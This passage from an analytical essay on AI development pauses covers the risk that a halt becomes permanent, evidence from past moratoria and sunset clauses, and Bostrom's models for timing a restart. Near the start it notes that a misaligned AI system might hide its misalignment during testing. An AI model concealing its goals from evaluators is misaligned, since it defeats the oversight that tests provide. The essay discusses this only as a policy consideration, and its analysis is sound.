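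**An impossible standard of proof.** Officials might refuse to end the halt until developers proved that their systems were safe. Good behaviour in tests could never prove this, because a misaligned system might hide its misalignment. The participant in the 2023 debate thought that developers might not meet this standard for decades, or even centuries, without a breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work inside. The problem is most obvious when a halt ends only when a condition is met, but officials deciding whether to renew a halt on its end date could ask for the same proof. They can avoid this problem by saying in advance how much risk they will accept.

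Permanent rules need not mean a permanent halt. Some supporters of a moratorium want strong restrictions to stay in place forever, but would approve individual systems once they are shown to be safe. Whether this amounts to entrenchment depends on whether any advanced system is ever shown to be safe.

### Other ways a pause can go wrong

The permanent ban is one of fourteen dangers on Bostrom's list. Some of the others would arise if a pause failed to stop development. Development might move to secret projects, less careful companies or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security might push it into the military, where the public would see less of it and the risk of a coup might be higher. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

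Even an effective pause could cause a recession, general pessimism and more conflict over limited resources. It would prolong the world's exposure to existing dangers, let chips and algorithms advance faster than the AI systems in use, and require a system of control that might push society towards totalitarianism.

Bostrom also lists several ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could damage later safety efforts. If governments paused too early, people might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse another. Badly designed rules might add paperwork without making AI safer. If governments ignored calls for a pause and no catastrophe followed, the public might ignore the campaigners' next warning. A campaign could also lead some people to violence, intensify the race between countries by drawing attention to AI's strategic value, or unite AI companies against safety researchers.

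Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, and acknowledges that calls for a pause might also do some good, for instance by attracting money to safety research. Many of the dangers matter mainly for deciding whether to start a halt or how to design it. The end date depends more on the dangers that grow with each extra year, such as economic damage, exposure to other risks and the power of the enforcement bodies. Chips and algorithms also keep improving during a halt, which makes resuming more dangerous. This is a reason to plan a gradual restart as well as to keep the halt short.

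### Would people forget to restart?

Grace doubts that people would forget about something so valuable, and compares the fear that a halt would become permanent to a burning person refusing to have the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. Grace also questions why the present generation should run huge risks to keep the decision for itself, as though later generations would be less able to act.

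This reply works if the yearly chance of lifting the halt holds steady, but it can fail if that chance shrinks. Suppose that once alignment is adequate, governments have a 5% chance of lifting the halt each year. They then take twenty years on average, and the chance that the halt is still in force after a century is only 0.6%. If the yearly chance instead starts at 5% but shrinks by a tenth each year, as investment fades, norms harden and the enforcement bodies gain influence, the chance that governments never lift the halt is about 60%. This can happen even if everyone remembers that AI is valuable, because the people who want it have less and less power to get it.

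Grace is probably right if the pressure to resume stays constant, and even more likely to be right if cheaper chips and the promise of cures increase it. Anyone who fears a permanent halt has to explain why that pressure would keep weakening for generations in every country able to build AI. An authoritarian world government could cause this, but a slump in investment probably could not.

### What a small chance of permanence costs

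If a delay is temporary, whether overregulation matters as little as Grace believes depends on whose interests count. If only existing people count, up to 620 million lives would be lost in ten needless years of delay, not much less than the 800 million expected deaths from a 10% chance of extinction. On the impersonal view, which also counts people who don't exist yet, a 10% chance of extinction is ten thousand times worse than the delay if humanity would otherwise last another million years, because ten years is only a hundred-thousandth of that future.

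The possibility that the halt never ends changes the comparison on both views. If only existing people count, each percentage point added to that probability is about as bad as 1.3 years of certain delay, so a 4% chance is slightly worse than a certain five-year delay. On the impersonal view, even a one-in-a-thousand chance is 200 times as bad as a five-year delay.

A halt can still be worth that risk if it makes AI much safer. Suppose resuming now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and a five-year halt would cut that risk to 10%. The table shows the average number of years people alive today could expect to live, using Bostrom's lifespans and the current number of deaths.

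| | AI reverses ageing (1,400 years) | AI adds 20 years (60 instead of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Resume now, with a 20% risk | 1,120 | 48 |
| Halt for five years, then resume with a 10% risk | 1,213 | 54 |
| The halt never ends | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of permanence at which the halt stops being worthwhile | 8% | 42% |

The more someone hopes to gain from AI, the less risk they should accept that a halt becomes permanent. In the first column, a permanent halt is almost as bad as extinction, because people lose 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years. In the second, they lose 20 of 60, and the halt remains worthwhile unless it is quite likely to become permanent. Both thresholds would be lower if life after AI were better, and higher if the halt reduced risk by more. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers in this kind of analysis, and the numbers here depend heavily on the assumption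 that five years would halve the risk.

On the impersonal view, the answer depends on how good the long-term future could be without advanced AI. If it would be half as good as a future with safe AI, the same five-year halt is worthwhile as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below 25%. If a permanent halt would require a global dictatorship that made the future worthless, the threshold falls to 11%. But if humanity could achieve 90% of what it would have achieved with safe AI, even a permanent halt would be no worse than resuming with a 10% risk.

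## Checking the risk of entrenchment against past moratoria

Scientists and governments have halted risky activities before while they waited to learn more, and those halts give some evidence of how often a temporary restriction becomes permanent. Five cases resemble an AI halt in this way: the halts on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), gain-of-function research (here, making viruses more dangerous to study them), whaling, and genetically modified (GM) crops in Switzerland and in the European Union. Two American laws, on assault weapons and on internet taxes, are less similar but had fixed expiry dates.

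| Restriction | Planned length | Actual length | What people were waiting for | Did it arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | No date | 7 months (July 1974 to February 1975) | Knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | A containment plan did; most of the knowledge came later |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | No date | 3 years 2 months (October 2014 to December 2017) | An assessment of risks and benefits, and a new policy | The policy did; the assessment left large gaps |
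| EU approvals of GM crops | No date | 5 years 7 months (October 1998 to May 2004) | Rules for labelling and tracing GM products | Yes |
| Commercial whaling | No date, but a review by 1990 | 40 years so far | Knowledge of whale stocks | Yes, for some stocks |
| Growing GM crops in Switzerland | 5 years from November 2005 | More than 20 years so far; the current term ends in 2030 | Knowledge of risks and benefits | Yes, in 2012 |
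| US sales of assault weapons | 10 years | 10 years (September 1994 to September 2004) | Evidence of the effect on gun crime | Partly |
| US state and local taxes on internet access | 3 years from October 1998 | Permanent since February 2016 | Agreement on how to tax online commerce | No |

### Halts that ended when new rules were ready

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses. The request had no legal force and was meant to last until researchers understood the hazards better or could stop the new molecules from spreading. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued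 ban on the most dangerous ones.

When the scientists decided to resume, they still didn't know how dangerous the work was, but they had a plan for containing it. The plan relied partly on bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which researchers had yet to finish developing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested the risks were smaller than people had feared. The scientists who decided when to resume were largely the ones whose work had stopped, so they didn't have to persuade a reluctant authority.

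In October 2014, after several accidents in US government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. It asked an advisory board to weigh the risks and benefits. Consultants compared the risks of different experiments, but data on laboratory accidents were too poor for a confident estimate of the chance of a pandemic. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

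The European halt on GM crops never had a legal basis. The EU approved no new crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Those rules applied from April 2004. A month later the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved imports of a GM sweetcorn after national ministers failed to agree. The United States, Canada and Argentina had brought a case at the World Trade Organization, which gave the Commission another reason to act. European farmers still grow very few GM crops, so the end of the halt mattered much more to importers than to farmers.

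Each of these halts ended once authorities had a procedure for going ahead, while large questions about the danger were still open. That is more reassuring for people who fear an endless halt than for those who fear ending one too early. The pause in Senator Sanders's bill could also end with rules in place but alignment inadequate. Recombinant DNA researchers could start with the safest experiments and learn from them. AI researchers may not be able to do this if the hardest alignment problems appear only in very capable systems.

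### Whaling and Swiss crops

The whaling moratorium began as a proposal for a ten-year halt, made by a United Nations conference in 1972. The International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, preferred to manage each whale stock separately. In 1982 its members, still unsure how many whales there were, voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to reduce commercial catch limits to zero from the 1986 coastal season. Under the decision, published in the commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the commission would carry out a "comprehensive assessment" by 1990 at the latest and then consider setting other limits.

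The scientists did much of what the decision asked. By the early 1990s they had estimated that hundreds of thousands of minke whales lived in the Southern Ocean, and had designed a cautious method for setting catch limits from uncertain data. When the Commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, the chair of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned. Members accepted the method in principle the next year but wanted an inspection system in place before anyone used it, and they never agreed on one.

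Many supporters of the whaling moratorium had little interest in lifting it, whatever the scientists found. Conrad's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* (2023) recounts that conservationists hailed it as a victory. By then, many of them opposed killing whales at all. The voting rule favoured them because any change to the catch limits needs a three-quarters majority, according to the California Coastal Commission's *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010). Opponents of whaling won that majority in 1982, and since then just over a quarter of the votes has been enough to stop the whaling countries from changing the limits. In 1989 the members refused even Japan's request to let four coastal villages kill 320 whales, as the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium* reported.

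Countries that wanted to keep whaling found ways around the moratorium. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged formal objections, which exempted them, and according to the International Whaling Commission, Norway and Russia have never withdrawn theirs. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan gave up its objection in the late 1980s but kept killing whales under research permits, then left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The moratorium has lasted 40 years without binding the countries most eager to break it. Whale stocks can recover even if some countries keep hunting, but an AI halt might fail if a single capable country ignored it.

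Swiss voters approved the moratorium on 27 November 2005 for a fixed term of five years. Supporters had argued that it would allow time for research, and a month after the vote the government set up a national programme to study the benefits and risks of GM plants. The programme's final report was due in mid-2012, more than a year and a half after the moratorium was set to end. In 2009 the government therefore proposed extending the moratorium to November 2013 so that the researchers could finish, as the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* explains.

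The report, published in August 2012, found no health or environmental risks specific to genetic modification, but expected little economic benefit for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. By then the government had a different reason for waiting. It wanted rules to protect farms that didn't use GM crops and to preserve consumers' choice, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*. The latest extension, from June 2025, runs to the end of 2030, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that a parliamentary committee had originally wanted only two more years, but the government asked for five, and the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42.

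The Swiss public never pressed for an end to the moratorium. *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering*, an article by VLOG, which campaigns for GM-free food, describes a survey in which 79% of Swiss respondents supported an earlier extension and 73% rejected GM crops. The survey came from a platform funded by the seed companies Syngenta and Bayer, so it probably doesn't exaggerate the opposition. The moratorium is also easy to tolerate, because field trials and imports of GM food remain legal.

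The 2025 statement on superintelligence makes resumption depend partly on strong public support, and the Swiss case suggests that this support might not come for decades.

### One law that lapsed and one that became permanent

The US assault weapons ban took effect on 13 September 1994 and expired exactly ten years later. It covered the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Congress had asked for an evaluation. Christopher Koper, the criminologist who led the research, judged in 2004 that renewing the ban would probably reduce gun violence only slightly, if at all. People could keep the guns and magazines they already owned, so ten years was too short to see the full effect.

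The evaluation probably didn't decide the outcome. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal of the ban to another bill, but then rejected that bill. House leaders never held a vote, although polls showed that most Americans favoured renewal and President Bush had said he would sign it. Opponents didn't need a majority, because preventing a vote was enough to let the law expire.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It also set up a commission to study the taxation of online commerce, but the commission did not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* lists eight temporary extensions, one for only eleven days. The Tax Adviser reported that the Senate then voted 75 to 20 to make the moratorium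 permanent.

The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that states and cities could collect up to $6.5 billion a year if they all taxed internet access. But they had no votes in Congress, internet companies had lobbyists there, and few customers wanted a new tax. As more people went online, the moratorium on these taxes became more popular and harder to lift.

Congress also twice let the moratorium expire before renewing it. According to the dates in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023), Congress renewed it eight weeks late in 2001, thirteen months late in 2004, and one day before the deadline in 2007. An AI halt could lapse in the same way even if nearly every legislator intended to renew it, and thirteen months could be long enough for a company to train a more capable system.

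Idaho had a similar accident on a larger scale. The state's administrative rules expire every year unless the legislature renews them, and in 2019 they all lapsed because of a quarrel among lawmakers, according to *Mut zum Gesetz auf Zeit* (Hoffmann and Kullas, 2026), a study for a German foundation that represents family businesses. The governor used the opportunity to rewrite the rules from scratch.

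### How often rules end on their expiry date

Researchers disagree about whether rules with sunset clauses (fixed expiry dates) usually expire. In *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005) looked at nine countries and found that the clauses had done little to reduce regulation. In practice, an expiry date alerts the agencies and interest groups that want to keep a rule, though it is meant to make them prove that the rule is still needed. These groups know the subject well and have reasons to work together, while officials who want fewer rules seldom have equally strong allies.

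By contrast, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most of the temporary laws it examined in Israel had expired. Such laws rose from 3.5% of legislation in the first parliament to 15.4% in the nineteenth. Many met needs that ended on their own. The first, in 1949, let the speaker of parliament stand in for the president during a trip abroad.

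Israel has often extended controversial measures. Kotler Hadari (2020) notes in *The political turmoil* that parliament has renewed the 1948 state of emergency every year since it was declared. During the coronavirus pandemic, lawmakers first let the security service track citizens' phones for 21 days, then extended the power into the following January. Bar-Siman-Tov suggests that a first approval makes the next one easier because it sets a precedent.

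Other studies and official records give actual rates:

| Rules | Sample | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|
| Australian regulations with a ten-year limit | Regulations on the government's expiry lists up to 2017 | 37% (20% lapsed and the government repealed 17% without replacement) |
| South Korean regulations, mostly with a compulsory review but no expiry | Regulations reviewed | About 20%, including some that officials only relaxed |
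| US antidumping duties | 255 decisions by the trade commission | 24% |
| Canadian antidumping duties | 85 reviews | 47% |
| EU antidumping duties | 82 reviews | 44% |

The Australian and Korean figures come from Hoffmann and Kullas, who want Germany to use more sunset clauses. In Australia, another 23% of the regulations ended only because a new version replaced them. The Korean figure comes from the government committee itself, and critics in Korea say many of the reviews are superficial.

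The Australian government also exempted some important rules from automatic expiry. The Migration Regulations, which govern who can get a visa, would otherwise have expired in October 2018. The minister argued that rewriting them would be expensive and create uncertainty for millions of visa holders. The lawyer Stephen Argument, in *Is ‘Sunsetting’ Limping Off into the Sunset?*, replies that many other agencies could say much the same. A 37% rate for all regulations may therefore overstate the chance that a government would let a major one lapse.

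Antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell unusually cheaply, make a better comparison because several countries apply a similar test. International rules require each duty to end after five years unless officials find that ending it would probably lead to more dumping and more harm to domestic producers. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, found that American officials ended about half as large a share of duties as Canadian and European officials did. The cases may have differed, but the gap suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on who applies the test.

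Entrenchment also depends on whether anyone defends the restriction. The US Commerce Department normally revokes a duty without a full review if no American producer asks to keep it. *Five-Year (“Sunset”) Review Status* (2009), a US International Trade Commission record, shows that the department had ended 130 of the 712 duties that came up for review from 1998 to August 2009, either this way or on other grounds. An AI halt would never expire for lack of interest, since many people would argue for keeping it and many others for ending it.

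Governments seldom base the length of a sunset clause on how long it will take to learn something. American states typically choose four to twelve years, according to Baugus and Bose (2015). Australia chose ten because a shorter period would have taken up more of officials' time. An expiry date can also win votes. Some Israeli lawmakers said they would oppose a law if it were permanent but could support it as a temporary measure, and *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* reports that Israeli government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills overall. An AI halt might therefore need an early end date to pass at all, and some who voted for it might already be planning to extend it.

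### Why some restrictions ended and others did not

New knowledge explains surprisingly little about which restrictions ended. Researchers gained it in the Swiss case and, for some stocks, in the whaling case, yet both restrictions remain. They had gained much less when scientists resumed recombinant DNA work or when NIH lifted its pause. People often supported a restriction for reasons that research could not remove, such as a belief that killing whales is wrong or a preference for traditional farming. Some supporters of an AI halt also have such reasons, including fears about jobs and concentrated power, and solving alignment would not change their minds.

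A clear test for lifting the restriction seems to help more. The European governments asked for specific rules, and once the EU had adopted them, further delay was much harder to justify. The whaling decision called only for an assessment and did not specify how many whales would be enough. Swiss voters heard that the moratorium would allow time for research, but nobody had committed to ending it if the results were reassuring. But a clear test does not guarantee that a restriction will be lifted, as the differences between countries' antidumping decisions suggest.

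Whether a moratorium ended probably depended mainly on who wanted it lifted and what they had to do to lift it. Biologists wanted to go back to work and had a large say in the decision. Opponents of the assault weapons ban only had to block its renewal. But whaling countries needed a three-quarters majority, and few Swiss farmers were asking for GM crops. If this explanation is right, AI companies would be in a strong position when a halt reached its end date. They would have money, as well as customers and governments that wanted the technology, and they too would only have to block a renewal.

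This supports Grace's view that people are unlikely to give up something valuable for good. Neither whaling nor Swiss GM farming was very valuable to most of the people who could have voted to bring it back. The two American laws had opposite outcomes, but both suited the industry concerned. Gun makers could sell more products, and internet companies avoided taxes. If AI companies had similar influence, an AI halt would be more likely to end too early than to last forever. But their influence could fade during a long halt if investors left and skilled staff moved to other work.

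### How much the record can say about AI

Three of the seven restrictions (43%) are still in force, but this share is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI halt would become permanent. Even if the seven were a random sample of similar restrictions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 80%. The sample is also not random, because people remember moratoria that lasted for decades or, like Asilomar, seemed to go well. Dozens of others may have expired without anyone writing about them. Restrictions still in force after 20 or 40 years could also end, as the Swiss moratorium might in 2030.

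That range is too wide to show whether a halt is worth the risk. In the earlier example of a five-year halt, people alive today should accept at most an 8% chance of permanence if AI could reverse ageing, or 42% if it would add only 20 years of life. The record is compatible with a chance above or below 42%. It might rule out a chance as low as 8% if an AI halt closely resembled these seven restrictions, but it differs from them in important ways.

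The biggest difference between these restrictions and an AI halt is commercial pressure, since none of them held back an industry with investment on anything like the scale of AI. Nor did any deny the public a technology that might cure most diseases. Both differences make a permanent AI halt less likely than one would estimate from the raw count. But none of the restrictions was meant to prevent human extinction. Officials who believed that one mistake could kill everyone might demand far more evidence than the biologists at Asilomar did, and voters might support them for a long time.

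The cases also provide little evidence about the harm of ending a moratorium too early. Congress could have passed another assault weapons ban after the first one lapsed, and a later president could pause gain-of-function funding again after it resumed. Nobody has yet had to decide when to lift a moratorium knowing that there might be no chance to reimpose it.

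## Calculating a date from an assumed rate of alignment progress

A formula that combines the losses from ending a halt too early with those from ending it too late can give the best end date. It needs three numbers: the risk of resuming immediately (p0), the rate of alignment progress (k) and the background hazard (m). Past moratoria provide no estimates of these, so the date is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it, though the formula does show which guesses matter most.

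### The basic rule

Suppose each year of the halt cuts the risk of resuming by the same proportion. After t years the risk is

risk = p0 × exp(−kt)

where exp(−kt) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −kt. If p0 is 50% and k is 10% a year, the risk falls to 45% after one year, 30% after five and 18% after ten.

Meanwhile the background hazard eats away at what safe AI could save. The share still there after t years is exp(−mt). A good outcome requires both surviving the wait and resuming safely, so

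chance of success = exp(−mt) × (1 − p0 × exp(−kt))

The first factor shrinks as the halt gets longer and the second grows. To find the best date, compare what one more year gains with what it loses. If the risk of resuming is now r, another year lowers it by about k × r. The year also loses a fraction m of what the halt is protecting, but resuming now would have secured that only with probability 1 − r, so the expected loss is m × (1 − r). The halt should go on while the gain is larger and end when the two are equal, which happens when

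r = m / (k + m)

With k at 10% and m at 2.5%, a year that starts at 50% risk gains 5 percentage points of safety and loses 1.25. At 20% risk it gains 2 points and loses 2, so 20% is the level at which to resume. The time needed to get there is

t = ln(p0 × (k + m) / m) / k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the starting risk is already below m / (k + m), the best halt has no length at all.

The rule matches an earlier model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom describes as trading the risk that accumulates while humanity waits against the one-off risk of creating superintelligence. In that model, the best time to create it is when the chance of success is growing, in proportional terms, at the same rate as the background hazard destroys the potential gain. In the example, when the risk is 20%, the chance of success is 80% and rising by 2 percentage points a year, a proportional growth rate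 of 2.5%.

The formula assumes that the danger begins when the halt ends, but companies would need time after resuming to build anything dangerous. If that took three years and alignment research kept up its pace, a government could lift the halt three years before the date the formula gives. If companies used chips stockpiled during the halt to move quickly, the delay might be too short to justify lifting it any earlier.

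### A worked example

The table shows the best length of halt when resuming immediately carries a 50% risk. The risk that remains on the end date is in brackets.

| Background hazard (m) | k = 2% a year | k = 10% a year | k = 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 0 years (50%) | 9.2 years (20%) | 6.2 years (8%) |
| 0.8% a year | 28 years (29%) | 19 years (7%) | 9.9 years (3%) |
| 0.1% a year | 118 years (5%) | 39 years (1%) | 17 years (0.3%) |

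The top row uses Bostrom's hazard for people alive today, and the middle row uses their actual current death rate. For a halt of several decades, the person-affecting answer lies between the two.

The bottom row is for the impersonal view. In it, m is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, and 0.1% is only an illustration. An older model on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell used estimates from a conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. The median participant gave human extinction a 19% chance by 2100, including 5 points from advanced AI. Spread over the model's 85 years, the other 14 points come to about 0.18% a year. With k at 10%, using that rate instead of 0.1% would shorten the best halt from 39 years to 33.

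The risk of entrenchment also belongs in m. Suppose each year of halt carries a 0.5% chance that the halt becomes permanent, and that this would be as bad as extinction. Adding this 0.5% to the 0.1% already in m shortens the halt from 39 years to 22. Someone who takes the impersonal view and worries about entrenchment can therefore arrive at a date not far from one based on the death rate of existing people.

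### Why slow and fast progress can both shorten a halt

In the top row of the table, the middle rate of progress gives the longest halt. When k is 30%, the risk drops so fast that there is soon little left to remove. When k is 2%, a year at 50% risk gains one percentage point of safety but loses 1.25 to the hazard, so waiting makes things worse from the start. At a 50% starting risk, a halt is worth starting only if k is larger than the hazard, m. If m is 2.5%, the longest halt that any rate of progress justifies is about 9.3 years, when k is roughly 8%.

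The same reversal occurs with a 0.1% hazard, but only at rates of progress below about 0.3% a year. Above that rate, slower progress means a longer halt.

The difficulty of alignment does not always favour a longer halt, though people commonly argue that it does. "Hard" can mean that resuming today would be very dangerous, which always favours a longer halt, or that research makes little progress, which favours one only up to a point. Someone who expects humans alone to make barely any progress, and who counts only existing people, has a reason to end the halt early or never start it.

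The rule also depends on k staying constant. In the earlier example of four independent problems, k starts low and rises, so the best halt at a 2.5% hazard lasts 26 years, compared with 9.2 years for a single problem.

Even when the inputs are right, the formula looks more precise than it is, because the chance of success changes slowly around the best date. With k at 10% and m at 2.5%, an existing person has a 64% chance of living to see safe AI if the halt lasts the ideal 9.2 years, about 61% if it lasts 5 or 15 years, and 50% if development resumes at once. Arguing over whether a halt should last nine years or eleven is therefore not worth much political effort. At a hazard of 0.1%, the ideal 39-year halt gives a 95% chance of success, compared with 91% for 20 years and 94% for 60.

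### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. A successful launch would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%. It falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years and make life no better.

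The 97% figure attracted a good deal of attention, but it answers a question few governments face, since it assumes that waiting can't make AI any safer. Bostrom then drops that assumption. The next model maximises the expected years of life remaining to people now alive, while safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Its solution is nearly the same as the basic rule. Launch when the risk has fallen to

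(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

where m0 is the yearly chance of death before superintelligence and m1 the chance afterwards. The small difference arises because people still die occasionally after a successful launch, and because the years they live while waiting also count.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
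| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These are the delays Bostrom reports, except for the 31.4 years. The paper gives 14.3, but a reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction. Most of the delays are under ten years. Long ones appear only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. With no progress at all, the best choice in the model would be to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk.

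Three adjustments change the delays without overturning the pattern. The table applies them one after another to a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly cut in risk | Basic model | With a 3% discount rate | Also with life twice as good | Also with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | 29.1 years | No delay | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
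| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Applying a discount rate means valuing a year of life less the further away it is. At 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years lived now, and one of 40 years is worth 18. Discounting reduces the value of the longer life people could gain much more than the value of the life they would risk, so they should wait longer before gambling. If there were no safety progress, they should never accept a 50% risk of death, because half of 33 is less than 18.

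The delay is shorter if life after superintelligence would be twice as good. This assumption can also reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life to begin. With progress of 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life would be no better, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life would be twice as good.

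The prospect of a better life after the launch justifies launching sooner only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With a 3% discount rate and alignment progress of 10% a year, Bostrom's formula never favours an immediate launch if the risk is above 34%, however good life afterwards might be.

The model includes risk aversion because ten extra years mean more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom takes a moderate degree of aversion from health economics research, and it lengthens the delays a little. With all three adjustments and a starting risk of 50%, the launch date the model gives still carries a 21% risk of extinction if progress is 10% a year, and a 4% risk if progress is 50% a year.

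### Waiting until the systems exist

A constant k also leaves out the large gain in knowledge that many people expect once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. Bostrom's multiphase model therefore splits time into a period before artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) and a pause between its arrival and its full deployment. Before AGI, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. When AGI arrives, researchers get a "safety windfall" because they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work.

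In the model, the risk first falls by 70% a year for 0.3 years, then by 25% a year for one year, by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. The pause that maximises welfare is usually short. For a starting risk of 50%, it ranges from under four months to about four years across eight scenarios, depending on how long AGI takes to arrive and how fast safety improves. For a starting risk of 1%, welfare is highest with no pause in all eight.

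Many of the recommended pauses are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years long. The assumed rate of progress drops at these points, so the recommended pause is often just the assumed length of the period of fast progress. The model shows that a pause should last as long as progress is fast, but it provides no evidence about how long that will be.

Together, the two periods of fast progress also reduce the risk only modestly, from 50% to 26%. In the scenario where AGI exists from the start and progress then slows to 5% a year, the model's launch date is when that slowdown begins.

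Bostrom also lets developers speed up the arrival of AGI. Suppose it would otherwise take ten years, with the risk starting at 50% and falling by 5% a year. The best policy in his model is then to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a 26% risk. Waiting ten years before the same pause would lower the risk to 16%. On the person-affecting view, the deaths during those ten years outweigh the ten-point reduction in risk. On the impersonal view, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting would add about one percentage point of risk and remove ten.

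Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It concerns when a halt should start as much as how long it should last. A halt that began today would stop development before AGI, when the model assumes only moderate progress, and would postpone the windfall. If Amodei is right that current models already give alignment researchers a lot to study, such a halt might still capture part of the windfall.

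The plan also requires someone to stop at the right moment. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little room for one of them to pause alone. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Such an agreement could take years to negotiate. A government that wants a 1.3-year pause to begin on the day AGI arrives would have to build the means to enforce it well before then.

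### Objections to the model

Most critics object to counting only existing people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this restriction striking because the paper's author helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Haggstrom calls the paper's statement that it sets future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets the author disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations while policymakers may take them literally.

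In the online discussion, Bostrom replies to other critics who make similar points that philosophers normally work out what follows from one moral theory at a time, and that the person-affecting view might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament" of several theories. He adds that governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than all possible future people, since they spend far less on storing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on services for people alive now.

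That is probably true, but governments may still give future people some weight, and even a small weight makes the best delay much longer. One commenter reran Bostrom's timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from 19% to 6%. Every delay in the table grew by at least four years. People who care mostly but not entirely about the living would therefore choose a very different date from the one the person-affecting model gives.

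Haggstrom also objects that the model measures well-being rather than what people want. Haggstrom thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but the studies behind Bostrom's figure for risk aversion presumably concerned ordinary lifespans, so they don't show how people feel about 1,400 years of life either.

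The paper also doesn't discuss consent. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. The formula can't include this requirement because it calculates which date is best for people, not who has the right to choose it. Bostrom makes a related distinction in reply to another critic, noting that a patient normally decides whether to have an operation, but someone can still analyse the odds to inform the decision.

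Another commenter attacks the 97% threshold by changing how the deaths are distributed. A footnote to the paper lets the risk be read as the share of humanity that dies at launch. Under the simplest model, it would then be justified to kill 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replies that the threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. There may also be a moral difference between killing people selected by lottery and allowing a technology to develop, and many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it means conceding that life expectancy alone can't determine the date.

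### How much depends on living for 1,400 years

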